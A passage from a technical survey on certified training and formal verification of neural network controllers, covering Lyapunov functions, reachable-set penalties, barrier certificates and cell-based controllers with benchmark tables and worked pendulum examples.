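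Developers of other verifiers can now test them on CT-BaB models through LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include in the VNN-COMP 2026 competition. Its controllers and Lyapunov functions come from CT-BaB, and a neural network replaces the quadrotor's exact equations. The benchmark can be used to compare verifiers on the same models, but not to determine whether another training method would have produced models that are easier to verify.

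### The cost of training

Certified training moves some of the verification work into training. The table gives the total time for training and verification, followed by the number of boxes at the start and end of training. The last two columns show the share of boxes proved by the end of training and the number of additional boxes α,β-CROWN examined to complete the proof.

| System | CEGIS total | CT-BaB total | Boxes, start | Boxes, end | Proved | Further boxes |
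|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 58,080 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 |
| Path tracking, large input | 13.1 min | 3.4 min | 40,400 | 596,100 | 98.4% | 60,079 |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 8.8 min | 11.9 min | 19,200 | 3.4 million | 99.7% | 134,187 |
| Cart-pole | not reported | 49 min | 12,480 | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 17,940 |
| PVTOL | not reported | 1 h | 46,336 | 19.0 million | 95.6% | 40.6 million |
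| Planar quadrotor | 1.24 h | 1.51 h | 46,336 | 29.0 million | 95.6% | 154 million |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 9.02 h | 2.8 h | 44,032 | 20.4 million | 94.0% | 2.7 billion |

On the planar quadrotor, training with CT-BaB took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time rose by about 20% even though verification was about 80 times faster. The benefit in this case is the larger region. On the quadrotor with lidar, CT-BaB reduced the total time from 9 hours to 2.8 hours.

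A high share of proved boxes doesn't guarantee a short proof, because the small share left unproved can still require most of the verification work. Both quadrotors had about 1.2 to 1.3 million unproved boxes at the end of training. For each of these, the verifier examined about 120 further boxes on the planar quadrotor and more than 2,200 on the quadrotor with lidar.

### How large the certified regions are

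In high dimensions, a modest increase along each axis produces a large increase in volume. The region for the quadrotor with lidar has 164 times the volume of the CEGIS region, but this corresponds to a factor of only 1.9 along each of its eight axes. For the planar quadrotor, the volume ratio of about 16 corresponds to a factor of 1.6 along each of six axes.

The certified regions also fill little of the search box. For the planar quadrotor, the region fills 1% of a box with a volume of about 5,400. With lidar, it fills 0.11% of a box that extends only 0.1 metre above and below the target height. These percentages can make the regions seem narrower than they are, because a region half as wide as the search box along every axis would fill only 1.6% of it in six dimensions and 0.4% in eight.

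Both results are well below the 10% target, partly because of the form of V. On the cart-pole, PVTOL and both quadrotors, V is a quadratic function with learned coefficients rather than a neural network. The certified region is therefore an ellipsoid, unless the search box cuts part of it off. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

On the pendulum with a large torque, the certified region already fills 88% of the search box, so the box is the main limit on its size. Independent work on the same system by Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, shows what a larger box can add. They trained on counterexamples and verified the results with mixed-integer programs. Their pendulum and path-tracking models have the same torque and steering limits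 as the large-input versions in the table above.

Their most successful neural V was a PLNet, which computes

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖².

The network G can change the distance between any two states only by a factor between μ and ν. This makes V positive away from the target by construction, and the ratio of ν to μ limits how elongated the certified region can be. The main experiments used μ = 0.5 and ν = 2.

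After training, Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept the networks fixed and checked successive rings around the original search box until verification failed or the box reached a set maximum size. The table gives average areas over five runs for their method and single results for CT-BaB.

| System | CT-BaB, original box | PLNet, original box | PLNet, expanded box | Quadratic V, expanded box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
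| Pendulum, large torque | 505 | 132 | 821 | 324 |
| Path tracking, large input | 20.8 | 13.6 | 24.2 | 55.8 |

CT-BaB certified the larger regions within the original boxes but the smaller ones within the expanded boxes, on both systems. On path tracking, even a fixed quadratic V with a trained controller gave a region more than twice as large as CT-BaB's.

This doesn't show that training on counterexamples is better. The two methods also use different conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli require V to fall throughout the box, which restricts the region before expansion. Their results show that a region's size can depend more on the chosen box than on the training loss. A CT-BaB model could in principle go through the same expansion.

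The structure of V also affects the size of the region. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli lowered ν from 16 to 1, the expanded pendulum region grew from 232 to 1,511, based on one training run for each value. They warn that tighter limits can leave the network too inflexible to train.

They also found that joint training from random weights often failed, so they first trained the controller to imitate an LQR. This makes CT-BaB's success without that initialization more notable, although they did not test CT-BaB.

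### More state variables

Shi and colleagues state that they tested only low-dimensional systems, as earlier work on Lyapunov stability did, and that verification may still fail after training. More training may then help, but may not be enough if the system has too many state variables.

With an even grid, the number of boxes needed for a given resolution grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Spread evenly over six dimensions, 29 million boxes would give about 17 intervals along each axis. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, the same number would give only about four, and keeping 17 would take more than 500 trillion boxes. CT-BaB reduces this growth by splitting boxes only where the bounds are loose, but does not eliminate it. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting the ranges of units inside the networks instead, as verifiers for image classifiers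 do.

Tighter bounds would also reduce the number of boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds on the second and third derivatives of V for use in branch and bound on a graphics processor. With a bound on the third derivatives, a verifier can approximate V by a quadratic function with an error that shrinks with the cube of the box's width. Verification took substantially less time than with methods that bound only V's values or run on ordinary processors. The method also allows for disturbances. But the computation it needs still grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually become intractable.

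Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, avoid splitting by proving contraction instead of a decrease in V. They train the controller together with a weighted measure of distance, under which any two nearby trajectories must move closer together. Contraction depends on the derivatives of the closed loop, and its margin doesn't shrink to zero at the target as the decrease in V does. The verifier can therefore check a whole box at once by testing 2ⁿ corner matrices for n state variables.

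For a quadrotor with ten state variables, this means 1,024 matrices, which a graphics processor can test in parallel. Training took less than 10 minutes, excluding compilation. The number of tests still doubles with each additional variable, but it grows much more slowly than the number of cells in a grid with 17 intervals per axis. A contraction proof on a box applies only while trajectories remain inside it, so guaranteeing convergence also requires a proof that they do not leave.

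## Training for safety over time with reachable sets and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target, but many tasks also restrict the path the system takes. A drone has to fly around obstacles before it reaches its goal, and a racing car never settles. Reachable sets can express these requirements over a fixed number of steps, and barrier functions can express them over unlimited time.

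### Why enclosures grow, and what training can change

In the earlier example, boxes around the states of the braked pendulum, with torque u = −2θ − 2ω, grew from 0.1 radian to about 7 in 100 steps. Suppose a box has half-width a for the lean θ and b for the velocity ω. The next lean is θ + 0.1ω and the next velocity is −0.1θ + 0.8ω, so the new half-widths are a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.8b. The minus sign in front of 0.1θ brings the pendulum back, but it doesn't affect the width of the box. In the long run, the half-widths grow by 4.1% per step.

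With a stronger brake, u = −2θ − 5ω, the new half-width for velocity is 0.1a + 0.5b, and the box grows by only 1.9% per step. After 100 steps it includes leans of about 0.8 radian instead of 7. However, the pendulum returns more slowly, and can still be 0.015 radian from upright after 100 steps, compared with less than 0.0001 under the original controller. A loss that rewards small enclosures can therefore favour a controller that performs worse, so training also needs a term for performance.

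Training can't make the boxes shrink in this example, because the new half-width for the lean, a + 0.1b, is never smaller than a, whatever the torque rule. The analysis also needs a better description of the set, such as a formula for each state in terms of the starting state. If θ = 0.1s and ω = 0.1t, where s and t range over [−1, 1], the lean after two steps is 0.099s + 0.018t, which is at most 0.117. Boxes give 0.119, but after 100 steps the formula gives a limit more than 100,000 times smaller than theirs. The formulas are exact for a linear system. The sine in the pendulum's equations and the units in a network add approximation errors, which still grow through later steps.

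Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value for every state, the smallest margin to the failure states along the worst possible trajectory. A positive value means that the state is safe. This avoids passing approximate sets forward. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers with imperfect perception. Neural controllers still require a network verifier to bound the possible actions, so some looseness remains. Standard solvers also work on a grid, so they suit only systems with few state variables. Lin and colleagues use the results to choose between settings of a controller, not to train its weights.

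### Penalising the size of the reachable set

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, an engine that computes reachable sets on a graphics processor and provides their gradients, so training can adjust a network to make the sets smaller. Training with DiffReach penalises the range of states reached over many steps, whereas the set-based reinforcement learning described earlier penalises the range of actions at one step.

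DiffReach describes each set with a linear Taylor model, c + Az + I. The vector z represents the uncertain starting state and the time, the matrix A describes how the current state depends on them, and the interval I contains all approximation errors. A general Taylor model can include many higher powers of z, but the number of these terms grows quickly with the number of state variables. Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms, or add a limited set of terms in which time multiplies z, because graphics processors handle fixed-size arrays much faster.

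The engine passes a set through a neural controller using CROWN, a linear relaxation method. Ordinary CROWN may give the upper and lower bounding lines different slopes, but DiffReach makes the slopes equal so that the result is again a linear Taylor model. For a ReLU whose input x lies in [−1, 1], the upper line (x + 1)/2 and the lower line x/2 combine to give 0.25 + 0.5x, with an error of at most 0.25. Shen and Chou report that earlier tools of this type usually converted the set to a box before it entered the network and so lost the information in A.

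In continuous time, DiffReach computes the controller's action and holds it constant until the next control update. It encloses the motion between updates using Picard iteration, which repeatedly substitutes an approximate trajectory into the equations of motion. DiffReach guesses an error interval and runs the iteration with it. If the resulting error interval lies inside the guess, the guess is sound. Otherwise, DiffReach enlarges the guess and tries again.

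The training loss is

(ordinary loss) + λ · ln(1 + V),

where V adds up the widths of the reachable set over all steps and all state variables, and the loss averages the logarithm over a batch of trajectories. For two steps of the braked pendulum, the widths are 0.22 and 0.18 after the first step and 0.234 and 0.162 after the second. V is therefore 0.796 and the penalty is 0.586λ. The logarithm keeps a few very large sets from dominating the training, because the gradient with respect to V is 1/(1 + V).

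The ordinary loss for a controller measures how much its actions and the resulting states differ from those of an existing controller. Shen and Chou apply the same penalty to learned dynamics models, whose ordinary loss is the prediction error.

Long horizons and large uncertainties make the loss unstable early in training, so the method uses a curriculum. It begins with one-step predictions and increases the number of steps while reducing the radius ε of the starting set from a large value to the desired one. Certified training of image classifiers usually increases ε from zero instead.

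### What DiffReach achieved

Shen and Chou trained controllers for two tasks. In the first, a robot pushes a T-shaped object across a table, and the state has five variables for the positions of the object and the pusher. In the second, the controller follows velocity commands for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units.

On 1,000 random starting sets, the networks trained with the penalty had much smaller reachable sets and only slightly worse accuracy or tracking. Shen and Chou show this result as curves, without a summary figure for the gain. They computed the sets with DiffReach itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much another verifier would benefit. They also simulated 64 states from each starting set through the true dynamics. For the penalised networks, the reachable-set volumes were much closer to those of the simulated states,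 which suggests that the enclosures had become tighter, not just that the system had become more cautious.

The enclosures still loosen over longer horizons. The table gives the median ratio of the quadrotor volume computed by DiffReach to the volume found by dense sampling, with horizons as multiples of the one in the main experiments.

| Quadrotor model | 1× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned discrete-time dynamics | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
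| Controller in continuous time | 1.9 | 3.8 | 18.6 |
| Same controller, starting set split into 8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

These ratios exclude cases where the computed set became infinite. This happened on 42% of the continuous-time trajectories, and on 24% after splitting. The discrete-time model is easier partly because it tracks only the quadrotor's three position coordinates.

The paper also reports a test on a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. Over 100 steps, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled sets in the position coordinates, and the calculation took 0.2 seconds. This tests the engine's speed, not the effect of training. The sets were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, where the computed range of the arm's tip was 1.8 times the sampled range in one direction and 2.0 times in the other. With 512 splits,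 these ratios fell to 1.5 and 1.4.

DiffReach is fast enough to use during operation. A planner that considers many action sequences can discard those whose reachable sets touch an obstacle. On a real robot arm, the planner replanned about 10 times per second while pushing the T. In simulations with large disturbances, this planner with penalised models succeeded more often than one with ordinary models and no reachable sets, especially on the quadrotor.

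These guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. If a model predicts less spread than really occurs, its reachable sets will be too small, and a penalty on their size pushes the model toward this error. The prediction loss counteracts this only at the states in the data. Shen and Chou suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error to the reachable sets.

### Starting from the target and working backwards

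Training can also use reachable sets as targets. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) first plan a single path to the goal, then work backwards from the goal to compute a zonotope around each point on the path. The zonotopes avoid all obstacles, and from every state in one zonotope, some allowed action leads into the next despite the disturbances.

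A separate network for each step learns to choose such an action. The loss measures the distance from the next state to the centre of the next zonotope, scaled so that the zonotope's edge is at 1, and adds an exponential penalty beyond 1. Training uses 70 sampled states per step, more than half of them near the edge, where steering back to the path is hardest. Each network's structure ensures that it outputs the planned action whenever the car is exactly on the path.

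The test system was a simulated car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, driving between three rectangular obstacles. Training took 7 to 9 minutes for each of three starting points. In 1,000 simulated runs from each starting zonotope, the car always avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. For one starting point, it also did so when Xu and colleagues enlarged the starting zonotope by up to 30%.

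The backward sets prove that a safe action exists, but not that the network outputs it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their controller has no formal guarantee and give a statistical one instead. They use conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with past ones, to bound the probability that a new run fails at 0.1%. This bound holds only if the new run's starting state and disturbances come from the same distribution as those in the 1,000 runs, so it doesn't cover disturbances chosen to cause a collision.

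They did not attempt a proof because verification tools scale poorly over many steps. The precomputed zonotopes could reduce this difficulty. A verifier could check each step separately, confirming that the network takes every state in one zonotope into the next. Error would not accumulate, because no check would depend on the result of the previous one.

### Splitting a task into parts with separate proofs

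Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, use this idea with longer stretches of a task. Their system is a simulated model of F1/10, a small racing car that steers with a laser scanner. They divide tracks into five types of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, and the proof has two parts:

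- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a bounded number of steps without touching a wall.
- Every exit region lies inside the entry region of whichever segment follows.

Together these prove that the car can complete any sequence of the five segments. At each boundary the analysis replaces the computed reachable set with the known entry region, so errors build up only within one segment.

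The car uses one trained network for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree right turns, and mirrors them to turn left. The 90-degree network also drives the straight segments. Other networks recognise the current segment from the laser readings, but they can be wrong, for example when a corner is still out of range. The verification therefore includes these networks and their mistakes. An algorithm uses simulated runs to propose the entry and exit regions, and the verifier Verisig checks them.

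Splitting the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks of several sizes on one complete track, and none finished a lap. They note a larger network or a different reward might have succeeded.

The proof needed small entry regions and a lot of computation. The proposed entry region is 8 cm wide and 24 cm long, with a heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second. To keep the reachable sets small, Ivanov and colleagues split the region for each turn into 1,000 parts. Each part took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the type of turn, for a total of about 36,500 hours across the four types. If each part used one core of their 80-core machine, this would take 19 days.

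The neural networks accounted for only about 5% of that time, so speeding up their analysis alone would save little. Most of the work came from the walls and the laser scanner, because whenever a ray might hit either of two walls, the analysis has to follow both possibilities. Some parts produced more than 70 branches. A less sensitive controller could still help, because it would keep the reachable sets smaller, which leads to fewer branches.

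A straight segment can have any length, so verifying a fixed number of steps isn't enough. Ivanov and colleagues found a small set of positions and headings to which the car always returns, and proved that it stays safe and moves forward in between. The same argument applies after each return, so it covers a segment of any length.

### Extending the proved horizon during training

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a controller to earn a high reward while being provably safe for the first K steps. They approximate the system's equations with a ReLU network, so the controller and the dynamics together form one deep network for each number of steps, whose outputs α,β-CROWN can bound.

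Training starts with a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and a grid of boxes that covers the starting region. It then proceeds one step at a time:

1. Compute the reachable set after k steps for every box, and collect the boxes whose sets overlap an unsafe region.
2. Train on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the overlap, until no overlap remains or a limit on the number of attempts is reached.
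3. Store the boxes whose sets came close to an unsafe region, include them in all later training, and continue with k + 1.

Suppose the unsafe positions lie between 2 and 3 metres and the computed range is [1.5, 2.2]. The penalty is the distance from the near edge of the unsafe region to the range's upper end (2.2 − 2 = 0.2) times the distance from the range's lower end to the far edge (3 − 1.5 = 1.5), which gives 0.3. It falls to zero once the range ends before 2. Without the stored boxes, training for step 30 could make the controller unsafe at step 10.

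Computing gradients takes more memory with each extra step, so Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into segments, enclose the states in a new box at the end of each segment, and compute gradients only through the last segment. The new boxes reintroduce some of the error that boxes cause, but training on the bounds reduces it.

Some starting states usually still lack a safety proof. The method groups them by the obstacle the system might hit or the limit it might violate, and trains a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every starting state has a proof. In operation, a lookup table selects the controller for the starting state, and that controller stays in use for the whole run.

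The table compares the method with five safe reinforcement learning methods that don't train on bounds. "Steps proved" is the longest horizon with a proof for every starting state. "Share proved" is the percentage of starting regions for which the verifier found a proof over the longer horizon in the second column. Each baseline figure is the best result among the five.

| Task (state variables) | Steps proved | Baseline steps proved | Baseline share proved | Reward | Baseline reward |
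|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following (3) | 80 | 8 | 99.8% | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles (4) | 50 | 13 | 82.6% | 401 | 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles (6) | 50 | 14 | 60.4% | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles (6) | 50 | 8 | 57.1% | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles (12) | 15 | 4 | 41.1% | 122 | 145 |

The tenfold gain in lane following is less impressive than it looks, because the best baseline already had an 80-step proof for 99.8% of the starting region, and covering the remaining 0.2% came with a 44% lower reward. On the other tasks, the baselines left a much larger share unproved. The new method's rewards on those tasks were similar to the baselines', except on the 3D quadrotor, where its reward was 16% below the best baseline's, though rewards varied considerably between runs.

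Training on bounds also made some controllers safer in simulation. The new controllers stayed safe for all 500 steps from every one of 10 million sampled starting states. The best baseline did so from 94.2% of the starting states in the vehicle avoidance task and 88.3% in the 3D quadrotor task. But the proofs cover at most 80 of the 500 steps, and they apply to the network that approximates the dynamics.

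### Barrier conditions and their verification

In continuous time, with dynamics ẋ = g(x), a smooth barrier function B must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- ∇B(x)·g(x) ≤ 0 at every state where B(x) = 0, with a gradient that is not zero there

The third condition means that no trajectory crosses the boundary outwards. It applies only on the boundary, whereas a Lyapunov function has to decrease throughout the region. In discrete time, one step can jump over the boundary, so the verifier has to check the states inside as well.

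A control barrier function has a weaker third condition, which requires only that at least one allowed action keep the system inside at each boundary state. A program selects such an action during operation, so the function serves as a run-time filter.

If B is a ReLU network, the boundary where B = 0 consists of flat pieces. For example, B = |θ| + |θ + ω| − 0.5 needs four ReLUs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its boundary is a parallelogram, and B is negative inside it. For small leans, the continuous braked pendulum follows θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −θ − 2ω. On the side where θ and θ + ω are both positive, the gradient of B is (2, 1), so B changes at the rate 2ω − θ − 2ω = −θ, which is negative. On the side where θ is positive and θ + ω is negative, the boundary is the line ω = −0.5, and B changes at the rate θ + 2ω = θ − 1, which is at most −0.5. The other two sides follow by symmetry, so a pendulum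 that starts inside the parallelogram never leans more than 0.5 radian.

Each piece has a constant gradient and needs its own check. The gradient is undefined where pieces meet, so those points need further checks. A deeper network can have thousands of pieces, many of which may be tiny and hardly affect the shape of the boundary but still have to be checked.

### Fewer pieces for the verifier

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that reduces the number of pieces. It takes the training states where B is close to zero and records which ReLUs are on. A sigmoid replaces each on/off value with a number that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so that training can use gradients. The method then clusters these states and penalises the sum of squared differences between the patterns within each cluster. Two states that differ in one ReLU add at most 1 to this sum. The clusters are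 necessary because a boundary with the same pattern everywhere would be a single flat plane, which can't enclose a region.

The verifier finds a first boundary piece on a line between a safe and an unsafe state. It then switches one ReLU at a time and uses linear programs to check whether the neighbouring piece is also on the boundary, until it has found every boundary piece. For each one, it tries a quick sufficient test first and solves the harder exact problem only if that test fails. Any violation becomes a new training state.

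The ablation changes only the penalty's strength, so it is some of the most direct evidence that training can make a certificate easier to verify. The table shows the number of boundary pieces at each penalty weight. The last column compares the safe region's size at the highest weight with its size without the penalty.

| System and network | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 | Relative size of region |
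|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, 4 layers of 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 1.04 |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 1.00 |
| Spacecraft, 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 1.00 |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 16 | timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | not reported |

The highest penalty weight removed 85% to 90% of the pieces on the two smaller spacecraft networks without shrinking the safe region. A low weight had little effect and sometimes increased the number of pieces. On three other obstacle-avoidance networks, the reductions were smaller, at 16% to 68%, and in one case the safe region shrank by 6%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the size of the safe region for the largest spacecraft network, so its lower piece count doesn't show that the verifier completed the proof.

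The ablation reports the number of pieces but not the verification time. In a separate comparison, the new verifier took 60 seconds on a spacecraft network with 4,918 pieces, while an earlier exact method took 299 seconds. If the time per piece stayed the same, the new verifier would take about 8 seconds on a network with 627 pieces. On a system with eight state variables, it took at most 22 seconds, while the earlier method and two general solvers did not finish in three hours. This speedup comes from the verifier and doesn't depend on the penalty.

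### Spacecraft and aircraft

In the spacecraft task from the *SEEV* experiments, one craft approaches another. The state has three position variables and three velocity variables, and the controller sets three thrusts. The proof shows that at every boundary state some allowed thrust keeps the craft in the safe region, but it doesn't show that the craft ever arrives.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, address both requirements for a spacecraft controller with a certificate that combines a barrier and a Lyapunov function. Its value is low at the starting states, high at the unsafe ones, and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the craft reaches its goal. The craft therefore never enters an unsafe state and reaches its goal within a bounded number of steps. A single certificate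 for the whole manoeuvre is hard to learn and verify, so they use a sequence of certificates, each guaranteeing that the craft reaches the region where the next applies, similar to how Ivanov and colleagues divide a race track.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal and colleagues also trained a controller for a proof by k-induction, which covers k consecutive steps instead of one. A craft may briefly move away from its goal while it turns, but its distance from the goal may still fall over every stretch of k steps. They used k-induction to verify that a controller eventually achieves its goal. Several other methods based on reachable sets failed to provide the guarantees they wanted.

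Lin and colleagues study an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates its position and heading from images from a camera on the wing, and the controller steers using these estimates. The analysis replaces the camera and the network with a bounded error in the estimate and assumes that the error always takes its worst value. The proof depends on the chosen bound, and a very large bound may make it impossible to prove that the aircraft stays in the safe area. If the aircraft can leave that area, the analysis also provides the sequence of errors that causes it to do so.

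### Systems with random disturbances

When disturbances are random and occasionally very large, a proof that covers all of them may be impossible, so the certificate limits the probability of failure instead. A supermartingale certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of V. The condition often fails near the target, because noise pushes the system away from it. For the braked pendulum with V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω², independent random changes in velocity with mean zero and standard deviation σ add σ² to the average of V at each step. A weaker guarantee that covers only T steps is still possible. V is at least 0.5 when the pendulum leans by 0.5 radian, so a pendulum that starts upright at rest reaches this lean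 within T steps with probability at most Tσ²/0.5. With σ = 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is 2%. For a neural controller, the verifier must bound the average of V over the noise for every box of states, which adds to the sources of looseness described above.

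## Controllers that take one action per cell of the state space

An abstraction-based controller takes the same action everywhere in each cell of a finite grid over the state space, so verifying it does not require bounding its output, whereas certified training only makes a network easier to bound. The controller can still be a neural network if its input is the cell rather than the exact state, as with the rounded collision-avoidance networks that Bak and Tran verified.

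### Looking up an action instead of bounding it

Suppose the pendulum's cells are 0.1 wide in both the lean θ and the velocity ω, and the controller computes u = −2θ − 2ω at the centre of the current cell. The torque is then −0.4 for every state with θ between 0.1 and 0.2 and ω between 0 and 0.1. The verifier runs the controller once to find it, however large the network is. For small leans, the next lean lies between 0.1 and 0.21 and the next velocity between −0.03 and 0.08, and both ranges are exact. If the controller instead computed u from the actual state and the verifier enclosed the torque in an interval, it would get [−0.6, −0.2] for the torque and a wider range, [−0.05, 0.1], for the next velocity.

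The new box overlaps four cells, so the verifier cuts it along the cell boundaries, looks up the torque for each piece and repeats the calculation. Because each piece has a single known torque, the verifier only has to bound the dynamics.

Taking one action per cell can remove most of the looseness in the analysis. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) analysed an ordinary controller for a system with two state variables, using Polar, a tool that approximates the network with polynomials. By the fourth step, the error margin was ±4.47 for the network's output and ±0.46 for the system's motion.

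The controller can't react to changes in the state within a cell. In the cell around the upright position, a constant torque can't balance the pendulum, so the pendulum drifts out and the action for a neighbouring cell has to push it back. The controller can keep the pendulum close to upright, but in general it can't make the pendulum converge to that position.

### How the number of cells grows

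Smaller cells allow finer control, but as with any grid, their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

| Intervals per axis | Cells, two variables | Cells, six variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 million |
| 20 | 400 | 64 million |
| 40 | 1,600 | 4.1 billion |

Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. The network computes actions on demand, so they don't all have to be stored, and the verifier visits only the cells that the system can reach. But a single box that spans three intervals on each axis still overlaps 9 cells in two dimensions and 729 in six.

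### Trainify: splitting cells when a proof fails

Trainify, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with coarse cells and repeats four steps:

1. Train the network with an ordinary algorithm such as DQN or DDPG. The network receives the lower and upper ends of the cell on each axis, so it has two inputs per state variable.
2. Build a graph of the cells. For each reachable cell, look up the action, compute a box around all possible next states, and add an arrow to every cell that this box overlaps.
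3. Check the required properties with a model checker, a program that examines every path through a finite graph.
4. If a property fails, split the cells where it fails and train again.

Because the graph is finite, a proof can cover unlimited time. In the mountain car task, for example, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the model checker can prove that the car always reaches the top eventually.

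With six state variables, splitting a cell in half along every axis would produce 64 new cells, so Trainify splits only along the variables that the property mentions. For example, the property that a car reaches the hilltop mentions only the car's position, so Trainify leaves the velocity intervals unsplit, even if they are the reason the proof fails. Trainify also doesn't check whether a reported failure can happen, so it may split cells and retrain unnecessarily.

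Trainify's proofs may be unsound because it computes the box of next states with numerical optimisers from the software library SciPy. On nonlinear dynamics, such optimisers can miss the true extreme, which makes the box too small.

In experiments on six small control tasks, Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property. Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool, verified 8 of 16 for ordinary networks. Six of the other eight involved properties that Verisig didn't support, so they aren't evidence that ordinary networks fail. In the remaining two, simulations found real violations.

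When the mountain car network grew from 16 to 200 units per layer, Trainify's time to verify that the car reaches the hilltop rose only from 27 to 29 seconds per round, while Verisig's rose from 46 seconds to over an hour. Trainify was slower on a small network for another task, taking 89 seconds to Verisig's 4.6, and it may also need several rounds.

Taking one action per cell has little effect on reward. Trainify's controllers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones in four of ten comparisons, the same in four, and about 12% lower in two, both on the same task. Training time per round ranged from about 45% less than usual to about twice the usual. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival method, acknowledges that treating the network as a black box, as Trainify does, should make verification more efficient, but reports that its own method needed fewer training steps on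 most tasks.

Reward also fell more slowly than with ordinary networks when the experimenters added moderate random noise to the states. A small error often leaves the state in the same cell, so the action doesn't change. But near a cell boundary even a tiny error can change the action, and these experiments don't prove a limit on the effect.

### Reachable sets on a fixed grid

Tian and colleagues choose the grid before training and keep it fixed. They add a layer to the network that replaces each state variable with the two ends of the grid interval that contains it. With cells 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3). They leave this layer unchanged and train the rest of the network as usual.

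Their verification tool, BBReach, cuts boxes at cell boundaries as in the pendulum example, but encloses the motion in continuous time. Cutting can multiply the number of boxes at every step, so BBReach merges boxes that overlap or nearly touch if their other edges almost line up. A merged box includes some states that the system can't reach, but merging kept the number of boxes small and stable in tests where it otherwise grew rapidly.

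The tests covered seven tasks, each with two to six state variables, and used four networks per task. The controllers had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. BBReach verified all 28 of its controllers. Polar verified 24 of the 28 ordinary networks. Verisig 2.0, which doesn't support ReLUs, verified 11 of the 14 ordinary networks without them. The table shows some of the times in seconds, all on one processor core. B1, B3, B5 and Tora are standard test systems.

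| System (state variables) | Hidden layers × units | BBReach | Verisig 2.0 | Polar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (2) | 2 × 20, ReLU | 42.9 | not supported | 3 |
| B3 (2) | 3 × 100, tanh | 4.3 | 357 | 91 |
| B5 (3) | 4 × 200, tanh | 8.2 | 1,443 | 157 |
| Tora (4) | 3 × 20, ReLU | 124.7 | not supported | 30 |
| Cruise control (6) | 3 × 20, tanh | 15.4 | 113 | 84 |
| Cruise control (6) | 4 × 100, tanh | 15.2 | 2,617 | 677 |

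The paper reports that BBReach was up to 182 times faster than Polar, but that figure is for BBReach on 20 cores and Polar on one. With one core each, BBReach was at most 45 times faster. BBReach was slower on 7 of the 24 networks that Polar could verify, by a factor of up to 14.

BBReach has the clearest advantage on large networks, because its running time barely depends on network size. Cell size affects the running time more. The cruise-control system has six state variables but took about a third as long as B1, which has two, because Tian and colleagues used finer cells for B1. The number of state variables therefore doesn't determine the running time by itself, although they warn that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

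The two kinds of network had similar reward curves during training, and the extra layer added less than 8 seconds to it. But the verification times come from different controllers checked with different tools, so it's unclear how much of the difference in times is due to each.

A 2023 follow-up from the same group replaced the constant action in each cell with a linear rule. This allows coarser cells, according to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026). A linear rule can also respond to the exact state, so it could make the pendulum converge to upright.

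### Controllers that are logic circuits

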